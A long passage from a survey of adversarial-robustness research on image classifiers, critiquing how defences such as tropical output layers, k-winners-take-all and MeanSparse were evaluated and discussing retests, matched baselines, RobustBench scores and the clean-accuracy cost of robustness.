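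With 64 features, two classes less often depend on exactly the same pair, but the gap between them still depends on at most four features at once. The attack also has trouble moving closer to the wrong class's centre. Suppose the largest differences from that centre are 5.0 and 4.9. Lowering the first by 0.2 reduces the distance by only 0.1, because the second is now the largest, and the gradient switches to it. Changing the pixels to lower the second may push the first back up.

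*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff et al., 2025) traces the failure to the layer's maxima and minima, which are not differentiable where two features tie. The paper adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack to the layer, and on MNIST the adapted attack succeeded more often than the standard one.

This improvement confirms that the original Carlini–Wagner result was at least partly due to the attack, but it does not show that the boundary stayed where it was. To find out whether the tropical layer moves the boundary, someone would have to compare the smallest successful changes to the same pictures for both kinds of last layer, or run an adapted attack at a fixed budget. One natural adaptation is to replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations while building the attack, then test the results on the real network.

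### What is left of the claim

The tropical layer adds little computation, as Pasque and colleagues say. On CIFAR-10, the tropical network trained in 2,409 seconds and the ReLU network in 2,445. Adversarial training of the ReLU network took 54,855 seconds on twice as many graphics processors. On MNIST, the MMR network took 97,380 seconds to train and the tropical network took 268, but part of that difference is because MMR ran without graphics processors. The tropical network's clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the ReLU network's on all three datasets.

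The layer also improves on an undefended network under the team's l-infinity attacks, at least after the ReLU figures are corrected using SPSA. Some of that gain may be real, because SPSA does not depend on the network's gradients and also succeeded less often on the tropical network than on the ReLU one. But the team ran SPSA for only 100 rounds of 128 random samples, and attacks without gradients often need far more.

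The tropical output layer is a low-compute defence, so it should be compared with a low-compute baseline, but the study doesn't include one. Pang and colleagues' fast adversarial training used fewer gradient computations per training image than the tropical network, which made 100 passes through the data. It reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the tropical network reached 28.5% under PGD at 4/255. The architectures and training recipes differ too much to show which defence is better, but fast adversarial training on the same ResNet-50 would have tested the study's claim better than full adversarial training.

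### A later claim with an easier test

Three members of the same team helped extend the idea to transformers, the networks behind language models. In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) use tropical distances to decide which parts of the input a network attends to, and report that the resulting network stays stable under "adversarial attacks" on eleven algorithmic tasks. One task is to decide whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a target. Under attack, the tropical network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 85%, compared with 2% and 3% for two versions with ordinary softmax attention.

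Hashemi and colleagues define robustness by the worst allowed change, but they tested random changes instead of searching for the worst one. They altered inputs with probability one half by a random whole number. In the subset task, that number was between 10 and 30, while the training values ran from −5 to 5. This tests how well a network handles unfamiliar noise, so a natural baseline would be a softmax network trained with similar noise. They compared the tropical network only with softmax networks trained without altered inputs. They also computed the correct answers from the original numbers, so a network that solved the altered problem correctly could have been marked wrong.

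## Re-evaluations of published defences

Pasque and colleagues' own results contained signs that one of their attacks on the tropical layer had failed. Other researchers have had to retest most defences to find out how much of the published robustness was real.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that argued for robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. One of them proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples rather than a defence.

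Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness at test time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The retest defeated six of the seven completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy. It only partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with a similar one from an image generator and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

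Both papers that survived re-evaluation used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, in line with its published claims. The other paper proposed cascade adversarial training, which trains a network partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier one. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure either, but that figure was only about 16% at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%. Comparing the cascade defence with an adversarially trained baseline at the same budget was enough to show that it was uncompetitive, without any new attack.

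### When the baseline makes the error look bigger

Thermometer encoding, the opposite case, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to stop the network from responding nearly linearly to its input, which they saw as the cause of adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
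|---|---|---|
| No encoding | about 0% | 47% |
| Encoding, original attack | 50% | 80% |
| Encoding, retest | 0% | 30% |

Under the original attack, the encoding would have appeared to beat a matched adversarially trained baseline by more than 30 points, but in the retest it scored 17 points below that baseline. The baseline's score was already roughly right, so only a better attack on the encoded network could correct the comparison.

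The baseline could still have revealed the problem in another way. The original paper also tested the encoded network on adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network without the encoding, and these cut its accuracy to 67%. The direct attack had full access to the encoded network but cut its accuracy only to 80%, so it was too weak.

### Four ways of changing the boundary

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they retested, often to that of an undefended network. They sent their results to the defences' authors, who confirmed them for twelve papers.

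Four of the thirteen defences change the classifier itself in ways that should reshape its decision boundary. The table shows their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Defence | Budget | Before the retest | After the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 8/255 | 13.1 | 0 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Mahalanobis-centre loss | 0.031 | 24 | under 0.5 |
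| Error-correcting output codes | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 |

The 24% for the Mahalanobis-centre loss is the accuracy that remained under a standard attack, before Tramèr and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence. The other figures in that column are the original papers' claims.

A k-winners-take-all network replaces the ReLU activation with a rule that keeps only the largest signals in each layer (the top 10% in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which signals are kept, which makes the class scores jump. This is deliberate, because the jumps make the gradient useless to an attacker. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the scores along a line, they found repeated jumps within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. An attack that averaged over many nearby inputs succeeded despite the jumps.

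This defence probably changed the decision boundary for the worse. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps create new adversarial examples at points that an ordinary network would classify correctly with high confidence. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ordinary activations keeps over 40% accuracy at this budget, so the new activation removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. Under the original attacks alone, the defence would have appeared to improve modestly on the same baseline.

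The Mahalanobis-centre loss trains a network to place each picture's features close to a fixed centre for its class. The network then returns the class with the nearest centre, as the tropical layer does, but uses ordinary distance. The largest score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, the same pattern that hid the gradients in defensive distillation. Rescaling the scores lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, but an attack aimed directly at the distances to the centres reduced it to almost zero. An undefended network's accuracy is also about zero in this setting, so the retest gave no evidence that the loss had moved the boundary to a useful distance.

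Error-correcting output codes replace one ten-class network with many two-class networks. Each learns a different random division of the classes into two groups, and the system returns the class whose pattern of group memberships best matches the networks' answers. This was meant to force an attacker to fool many networks at once. Much of the claimed 57% accuracy under attack came from a series of logarithms and other functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these steps while building the attack brought accuracy below 20%, and a more thorough search brought it below 5%.

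The original paper plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and argued that the steep fall ruled out gradient masking. But accuracy levelled off near 40% at a budget where any classifier should fail. Comparing the curve with that of an undefended network, whose accuracy falls to zero, would have helped show the problem.

Ensemble diversity trains several networks together, with a penalty that makes them differ in which wrong classes they rank as most likely. The method does not mask gradients, and the original attack had stopped too early. Taking larger steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the attack for longer lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different kind lowered it to zero.

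The ensemble paper included a strong baseline, a leading adversarially trained network. At a budget of 0.02, it reported 30.4% accuracy for the ensemble and 27.8% for the baseline. Tramèr and colleagues considered this result unlikely and noted that the ensemble paper's main text did not mention it. When a defence that never trains on adversarial examples beats a network that does, the first explanation to check is that the attack was too weak.

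### Adding a defence to adversarial training

Many of these papers also combined their method with adversarial training and reported that the combination did better than either alone, but the retests often found the reverse. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, in per cent.

| Added defence | Combination, original attack | Combination, retest | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
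| Thermometer encoding | 80 | 30 | 47 |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0 | 0.16 | over 40 |
| ME-Net | 50 | 32 | over 40 |
| Mixup inference | 57 | 43.9 | 42.5 |

ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Mixup inference blends the image with others and averages the network's predictions. The baseline for mixup inference is a network trained with a variant of adversarial training and tested without the blending.

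Adversarial training works only as well as the attack it uses. If an added component defeats that attack, the network trains on perturbed images that are not close to the worst case, and it does not learn to resist images that are. Athalye and colleagues give this explanation for thermometer encoding, and Tramèr and colleagues think it likely for ME-Net. Gradient masking can therefore reduce robustness as well as hide the lack of it, because it weakens the training that would otherwise have moved the boundary.

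Mixup inference avoids this problem because it acts only at test time, so its matched baseline, the same network with the blending switched off, needed no extra training. Under the original attack, comparison with that baseline suggested a gain of about 15 points. In the re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues, the gain was 1.4 points. This result is roughly neutral, and the gain is too small to count as a benefit because they stopped before trying longer or repeated attacks.

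### Scoring defences by their gain over no defence

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tests nine defences against a weaker attacker, who cannot see the network's weights. In the main test, the attacker records the defence's answers to a set of training pictures and trains a copy on the pictures and answers. The attacker then builds adversarial examples for the copy and tries them on the defence.

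Each defence's score was the defended network's accuracy on attacked pictures minus an undefended network's, so an increase from 40% to 50% scored 10 points. Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack on CIFAR-10, and the same number did so on Fashion-MNIST.

Three of the nine were boundary-altering defences that Tramèr and colleagues had also retested. On CIFAR-10, ensemble diversity did slightly worse than no defence. Error-correcting codes also did worse than no defence, except when the attacker had only 1% of the training data. The k-winners-take-all network did about the same as the undefended network or slightly worse.

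These results add to the white-box retests because an attack built on a copy never uses the defence's own gradients, so gradient masking cannot directly inflate the score. If any of the three methods had moved the boundary well away from the test images, fewer of these attacks should have worked.

The networks' scores did not match exactly. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the k-winners-take-all network's slightly lower score to differences between two software libraries, which also lowered its clean accuracy. They have no explanation for the result on ensemble diversity, whose clean accuracy was slightly higher than the undefended network's.

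The defences that passed the 25-point mark had other drawbacks. On CIFAR-10 they were Buffer Zones, which gained up to 66.7 points, and a detector called The Odds are Odd, which gained up to 31.9. Both can refuse to classify a suspicious input, which also deprives the attacker of labels for training the copy. The strongest version of Buffer Zones lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. The Odds are Odd was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated, and their white-box attack evaded it every time.

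Mahmood and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial training because it can be added to almost any defence, and they wanted to know what each defence contributes by itself. This is a good reason not to combine it with the nine defences, but they could still have tested an adversarially trained network as a separate entry. Without one, the study can show that a defence is barely better than no defence, but not whether the more successful ones are worth choosing over adversarial training, the usual alternative.

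### Ensemble everything everywhere

Retests have continued since 2020, and one of the most instructive examined "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The defence feeds a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers, and combines the predictions with a ranking rule. The rule gives each class its third-highest adjusted score, so errors in one or two layers cannot determine the final prediction.

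The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These figures were close to or above those of the best adversarially trained networks of the time, and the defence needed no adversarial training. It kept high clean accuracy and, unlike randomised smoothing, ran the network only once per picture.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code. The larger models behind the highest claimed robust accuracies were not public, so the re-evaluation started from a somewhat lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results in per cent, on 100 test images per dataset.

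| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Adaptive attack based on PGD | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Adaptive attack based on APGD | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Better of the two for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Both adaptive attacks average over the defence's randomness and avoid the ranking rule while building the adversarial examples. Two teams developed the attacks separately before working together, and got similar results. The agreement matters because the first version of the retest had a bug, mentioned earlier, that let perturbations grow to ten times the limit. Each stage of that attack measured the limit from the output of the stage before. Fort, the defence's co-author, found the mistake. The corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness, but the bug shows that a retest needs the same scrutiny as the paper it criticises.

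The defence's claimed scores already matched or beat the best ones, so the comparison made it look like a breakthrough. A stronger adversarially trained baseline would not have revealed that the defence's ranking rule was hiding the gradients. A more useful baseline was the same network with a plain average in place of the rule. Attacks on that version worked much better, so the rule was either making the network robust or hiding the gradients. Many adversarial examples built on the plain version also fooled the full defence, which showed that the rule was hiding the gradients.

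### Why readable gradients were not proof

The blank-image test mentioned earlier, in which an attack aimed at the class "cat" produced recognisable cat-like features, was part of the argument that the defence worked. Researchers had seen such features in adversarially trained networks, so they seemed to be a sign of robustness.

Many robust networks have readable gradients, but a network can have readable gradients without being robust, so they don't establish robustness. The blank-image test allows changes of any size and shows what the network responds to when the image changes a lot. Robust accuracy at 8/255 depends on whether any harmful change exists very close to a real photograph. A network may respond to ears and whiskers when the whole image can change, and still be sensitive to a faint pattern with no recognisable shape.

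Some of the successful perturbations that Zhang and colleagues found against the defence were clearly interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others were not. ME-Net had earlier also produced interpretable perturbations, and its version without adversarial training kept only 15% accuracy in the 2020 retest.

### A front end that defeats the standard test

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a system that only appears robust, to show how wrong a standard evaluation can be. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate.

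The front end contains no rounding, randomness or other step known to spoil gradients. Yet adding it to an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 0% to 88% under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, and accuracy was still 75% under the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have caught the problem.

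It no longer detected this when Boytsov and colleagues combined three such systems and picked one at random for each query. The table gives results on 500 CIFAR-10 images, in per cent. The last column is for attacks that ignore the front end when building the adversarial examples.

| Random choice among three systems | Clean | Attacks from AutoAttack | Attack ignoring the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
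| Ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers | 91 | 70 | 3 |
| Classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| Classifiers adversarially trained at 8/255 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

A score of 90.8% would have been about 20 points above the best score on the RobustBench leaderboard, 71.1% in the comparison by Boytsov and colleagues. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but a researcher could easily run AutoAttack on one. Boytsov and colleagues report that AutoAttack then only gives a warning, which is easy to miss. The warning suggests an alternative version that contains only gradient attacks, the kind the front end defeats.

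AutoAttack gave plausible scores for random ensembles of three different kinds of adversarially trained network without front ends. The scores were slightly below the average of the members' own scores, so randomness alone did not make AutoAttack unreliable. Ordinary PGD, however, greatly overestimated robustness, leaving 64% accuracy on an ensemble whose members averaged 30%.

The right baseline could have shown, almost by itself, that the apparent robustness was an illusion. The front end returns nearly the same picture it receives, so the complete system makes nearly the same decisions as the frozen classifier behind it, and its decision boundary can hardly have moved. Most of the pictures produced by attacking the bare classifier as a baseline would also have fooled the complete system.

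### A 2026 defence that assumes an unaware attacker

*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The defence makes 31 altered copies of each picture by cropping, blurring, compressing or adding noise, and checks how CLIP's internal features change. If the picture has been attacked, the copies' features tend to shift in the same direction, because the alterations partly undo the attack. The defence then moves the features two and a half times as far in that direction before classifying them.

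In the main tests, the attacker knows everything about CLIP but nothing about the defence. With perturbations of up to 4/255, average accuracy over ten datasets was higher on attacked images (93.8%) than on clean ones (67.8%). Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial perturbations contain information about the true decision boundary.

True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attack budget allows leaving the image unchanged. The score of 93.8% is above the defence's clean accuracy, so the attack was far from the worst case for this system. The only baseline needed to see this was the clean accuracy, which was in the same table.

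The extra accuracy came from the attack's use of the correct labels. PGD pushes a picture away from its true class even if CLIP had already misclassified it. By reversing the push, the defence can find a correct answer it could not find from the clean picture. When Liu and colleagues built the attacks on six of the datasets from CLIP's own predictions instead, accuracy on attacked pictures fell to 66.8%, just below the 67.5% on clean pictures.

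They also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it, and reported the results in an appendix. The table gives percentage accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects.

| Model and budget | Clean | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50, 1/255 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 50.79 |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 1.29 |

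In the main tests, an adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 kept 64.1% accuracy at 1/255 and had 78.2% clean accuracy. Against an attacker who knows about it, the new defence is therefore less robust than this baseline, though more accurate on clean images. In the paper's main table, the defence seems to be ahead by more than 34 points.

In the defence's favour, Liu and colleagues say that public models with private defences are common in practice, so an unaware attacker is realistic. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. Zhang and colleagues built attacks on public CLIP models with ordinary PGD and used them to fool commercial systems they could not inspect. But they also point out that an attacker can try several versions privately and use whichever works, which would also help against a secret defence.

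Liu and colleagues also note that about 81% of the pictures from the stronger aware attack still showed the common shift, so a system could detect them. However, that attack was designed only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who also wanted to avoid detection would try to reduce the shift, and the test does not show how hard that would be.

### The same mistake in privacy research

Fixed attacks have misled researchers outside this field too. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct a network's training data, such as photographs of faces. Earlier work found that networks that leak less data to these attacks tend to be less robust to adversarial examples, though some recent privacy defences seemed to be exceptions. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) retested such defences with attacks adapted to them and recovered substantially more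 data. The defences then fitted the pattern much better, so part of their apparent advantage came from testing them with fixed attacks.

### What the failure rates can and cannot tell us

Published defences failed re-evaluation in seven of nine cases in 2018 and in all thirteen cases in 2020. Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences not based on adversarial training "all end up broken without exception". These numbers don't measure the share of all defences that fail, because retesters choose which defences to test.

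The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample because it covered every paper of one kind at one conference, but there were only nine. Even if those nine had been a random sample of defences, seven failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. Conferences also tend to accept papers with impressive results, so the sample may over-represent defences whose robustness has been overestimated.

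For the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences that each illustrated a different idea. If they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They did not drop any after seeing the results, which rules out one kind of selection bias. But they wanted cases that would teach readers how to design attacks, so a defence that looked sound would have been a poor choice. The nine defences in the black-box study include four of these thirteen, so the two studies are not independent evidence about defences in general.

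Publication probably adds to the bias. A team that fails to break a defence has much less to write about than one that succeeds, and its failure may only mean that it missed an attack that works. We therefore hear about few of the defences that withstand these attacks.

The way defences are selected for re-evaluation does not weaken the evidence about any particular one. If an attack within the stated budget reduces the accuracy of error-correcting codes to below 5%, that result holds regardless of why someone chose to test them. Selection also does not explain the contrast with adversarial training, because researchers have attacked Mądry and colleagues' method more than almost any other and its accuracy has fallen by only a few points.

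Even when a defence's robustness claim has been refuted, the underlying idea may also still have some value. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness, and ME-Net's remaining 15% suggests that its network learned something useful. Retesters usually stop once they have refuted the published figure, so their results are a poor guide to how much robustness is left. To measure that, someone would have to run the strongest available attack on both the defence and a matched baseline, and report the difference even if only a few points.

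## Surveys of many models: leaderboards and the cost in clean accuracy

Most of the comparisons so far involve a few networks, often trained and tested by the team that proposed the defence. A leaderboard applies one test to many published models, so readers can see whether a new defence with 50% robust accuracy is close to the best or 20 points behind it.

Before the RobustBench leaderboard, researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two adversarially trained networks per dataset. *RobustBench* raises the concern that some attacks had over-fitted to those two. Each of its adversarial tracks has a fixed dataset and perturbation budget: 8/255 under l-infinity for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 under l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under l-infinity for ImageNet. Other tracks measure accuracy on images with fog, blur and similar damage that no attacker has optimised.

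### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench accepts a model only if it meets three conditions, which exclude several of the defences discussed earlier.

- The model's gradients must not be zero over most of the input space. This excludes defences that round pixel values, such as thermometer encoding, because gradient attacks fail on them and gradient-free attacks are weaker.
- The model must give the same answer every time it sees the same picture. This excludes randomised smoothing, mixup inference and the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them does not always solve the problem. It also changes what robust accuracy means, since a picture may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
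- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture. This excludes Defense-GAN, which searches an image generator for a similar picture. Computing gradients through such a search is very difficult or very expensive.

The team argues that defences breaking these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works well on all of them. It acknowledges that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plans to relax them if better tests appear. The rules exclude randomised smoothing even though it comes with a proof of robustness, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it.

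Meeting the conditions is not evidence of robustness either. Error-correcting codes and the tropical output layer have non-zero gradients, no randomness and no inner search, but standard attacks overestimated their robustness. RobustBench therefore supplements its own AutoAttack run on each model with outside tests. If any other attack finds a lower accuracy, the leaderboard also lists that figure as the "best known" one. RobustBench also accepts models with certificates but ranks them by accuracy under attack, so the leaderboard does not show the certified scores discussed earlier.

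The project also distributes more than 80 of the networks in a library. A researcher can load one by name and check whether a new attack lowers its accuracy to the listed figure. The library's undefended WRN-28-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, is useful for the same check. The released networks are limited as baselines because, as described earlier, they rarely share a new defence's training recipe.

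### Current scores

MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it as the most robust model in all four attack tracks. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal signals, so the original network is an almost perfect matched baseline. Both versions are on the leaderboard, and the table gives their robust accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the best known figure, taken from *RobustBench*'s model tables.

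| Track | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 84.97 | 87.28 | 84.33 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

MeanSparse seems to add between 1.6 and 2.6 points under AutoAttack, but it loses about half a point in every track under the best known attack. Some other test must have lowered its scores, probably because of gradient masking. When MeanSparse removes small variations, it also removes the gradients that pass through them. On the current evidence, MeanSparse does not make these networks more robust, and Bartoldson and colleagues' original network leads on CIFAR-10.

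A newer result is higher but isn't on the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which ones to compare. On CIFAR-10 it reached 95.76% clean accuracy and about 74.9% under AutoAttack. The next table compares their results with the highest best-known figure in each track, listing clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent.

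| Track | Highest on RobustBench | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.7 / 73.7 | 95.8 / 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 95.5 / 85.0 | 97.0 / 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.2 / 42.7 | 82.5 / 44.1 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.6 / 59.7 | Not tested |

Wu and colleagues used only AutoAttack, which is less of a concern for an ordinary adversarially trained network than for MeanSparse. The leaderboard has become dated. As of September 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed in March of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms (2025), a catalogue of research software. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Supporting a claim that a defence is the most robust therefore requires searching recent papers as well as checking the leaderboard.

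### What caused the gain?

Each of the ten highest CIFAR-10 entries in RobustBench's tables is an adversarially trained network or a system built around one. Two of them combine a robust network with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy, and reach about 95% clean and 68% to 70% robust accuracy.

The ranking does not show why one network beats another. Wu and colleagues' best network, a large vision transformer, has a robust accuracy 3.9 points above the 71.07% of the earlier WideResNet they use as their main comparison. When trained for the same number of passes through the data as that WideResNet, the transformer scored 72.17%, a gain of 1.1 points. The other 2.8 points came from training it five times as long.

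The architecture probably helps. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet scored about 1.2 points less than the transformer, even though they also trained for a long time, on more and better generated images. Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, but when they tried the new one on a WRN-28-10, its robust accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

A network can rank higher without a new method. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training compute as an earlier record holder to train a network less than a third the size on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

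Several boundary-altering defences appear on the leaderboard, all combined with adversarial training. GAIRAT and DyART give more weight to images near the boundary. Hypersphere embedding rescales the features and the last layer's weights to length one, so only the angles between them affect the scores. Learnable boundary guidance trains the robust network to match the scores of an ordinarily trained one. The table compares each defence's accuracy, in per cent, with that of another entry with the same architecture.

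| Boundary-altering entry | Clean | Robust | Entry with the same architecture | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, extra images | 89.4 | 59.6 | Adversarial training, extra images | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1 | 53.7 | Adversarial training, stopped early | 85.3 | 53.4 |
| Learnable boundary guidance | 88.2 | 52.9 | TRADES | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| DyART | 93.7 | 63.9 | TRADES, generated images | 92.4 | 67.3 |

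None of the four is clearly more robust than its neighbour. GAIRAT's lead of 0.1 points is meaningless, particularly since its entry uses a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website. Learnable boundary guidance has the most interesting result: its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher than that of TRADES at nearly the same robust accuracy, a difference hidden in a ranking by robust accuracy. However, different teams trained these networks with different recipes, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to what each method contributes.

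MMA, which enlarges the margins of individual images, ranks last among the 75 defended CIFAR-10 networks in the library, with 41.4% robust accuracy. Its own paper reported 47.2%. The low rank is partly due to MMA's age and small network, so it is weak evidence against enlarging individual margins.

### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but not what it would have been without a defence. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 robust models in the four attack tracks. The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an undefended reference, so a negative gap is a loss of clean accuracy.

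Bunzel compared robust models with several references. Some came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results: the best undefended model, the median one, and the median of the top ten. Bunzel computed these with and without models that had extra training data. The other two references were, for each robust model, the best model published by the same year and an undefended network with the same architecture. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

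| Track | Robust models | Same architecture | Exact matches only | Median undefended model | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.1 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −24.3 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −9.5 | −17.9 |

The mean cost therefore ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points against the same architecture and from 7.7 to 29.5 against the best undefended model. Matching by year changes little, because the best CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020. (Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One puts the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model at 64% or less, although the mean in the table is 87.5%, so the tables are the safer guide.)

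These averages include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best undefended model. This is about half the gap for the whole track. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models are still 21.2 points below the best undefended model.

Bunzel found an undefended reference accuracy for 184 of the 186 models. For 94 of them, no one had published the undefended accuracy of the same architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. Those 94 include 55 models in the CIFAR-10 l-infinity track, 11 in the l2 track and 28 on CIFAR-100.

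WRN-70-16, the architecture of many leading entries, has no published undefended score, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of the much smaller WRN-40-8 instead. But the reference score for WRN-28-10, which is also smaller than WRN-70-16, is 96.0%. An undefended WRN-70-16 would probably do at least as well, so the substitute understates how much clean accuracy is lost by making the network robust. It also explains why one network in the l2 track appears to gain 0.4 points of clean accuracy from its defence.

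The CIFAR-100 gap is 17.5 points across all 38 models and 14.0 points across the ten with exact matches. The 3.5-point difference may not come entirely from the substitutes, because those ten models may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Which undefended reference is fair?

The best undefended model is a poor baseline for measuring how much clean accuracy a defence loses. On ImageNet that model is CoCa, which has 91.0% accuracy and was trained on billions of images with text. The robust networks were mostly trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so much of the 17.9-point gap comes from data and model size. Excluding models trained on extra data should fix this, but Bunzel's best score "without extra data" is also 91.0%. The filter relies on labels from Papers with Code, which Bunzel warns may be unreliable and which seem to be wrong here.

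Comparing models with different architectures can also hide a loss of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' robust transformer has 82.45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, higher than the 80.75% that Bunzel lists for an undefended WRN-28-10. But the transformer has over eight times as many parameters and was trained on 50 million generated images. An undefended transformer of the same size, trained on the same images, might have scored much higher.

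Even for one architecture, the undefended network's clean accuracy depends on who trained it. RobustBench's undefended WRN-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, while Bunzel's published figure for the same design is 96.0%. A robust WRN-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy is therefore either 2.3 or 3.6 points lower, depending on which baseline is used. The fairest way to measure how much clean accuracy a defence loses is to train the undefended network with the same data, architecture and effort, as in the two-by-two design.

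A matched baseline can still be misleading if the setup it shares with the defended network is weak. The tropical network lost no clean accuracy compared with its matched baseline, but on CIFAR-10 both were more than 22 percentage points below Bunzel's reference for an undefended ResNet-18. Papers should therefore report a matched undefended network to show how much clean accuracy the defence loses, and a good published one to show whether the starting point was reasonable.

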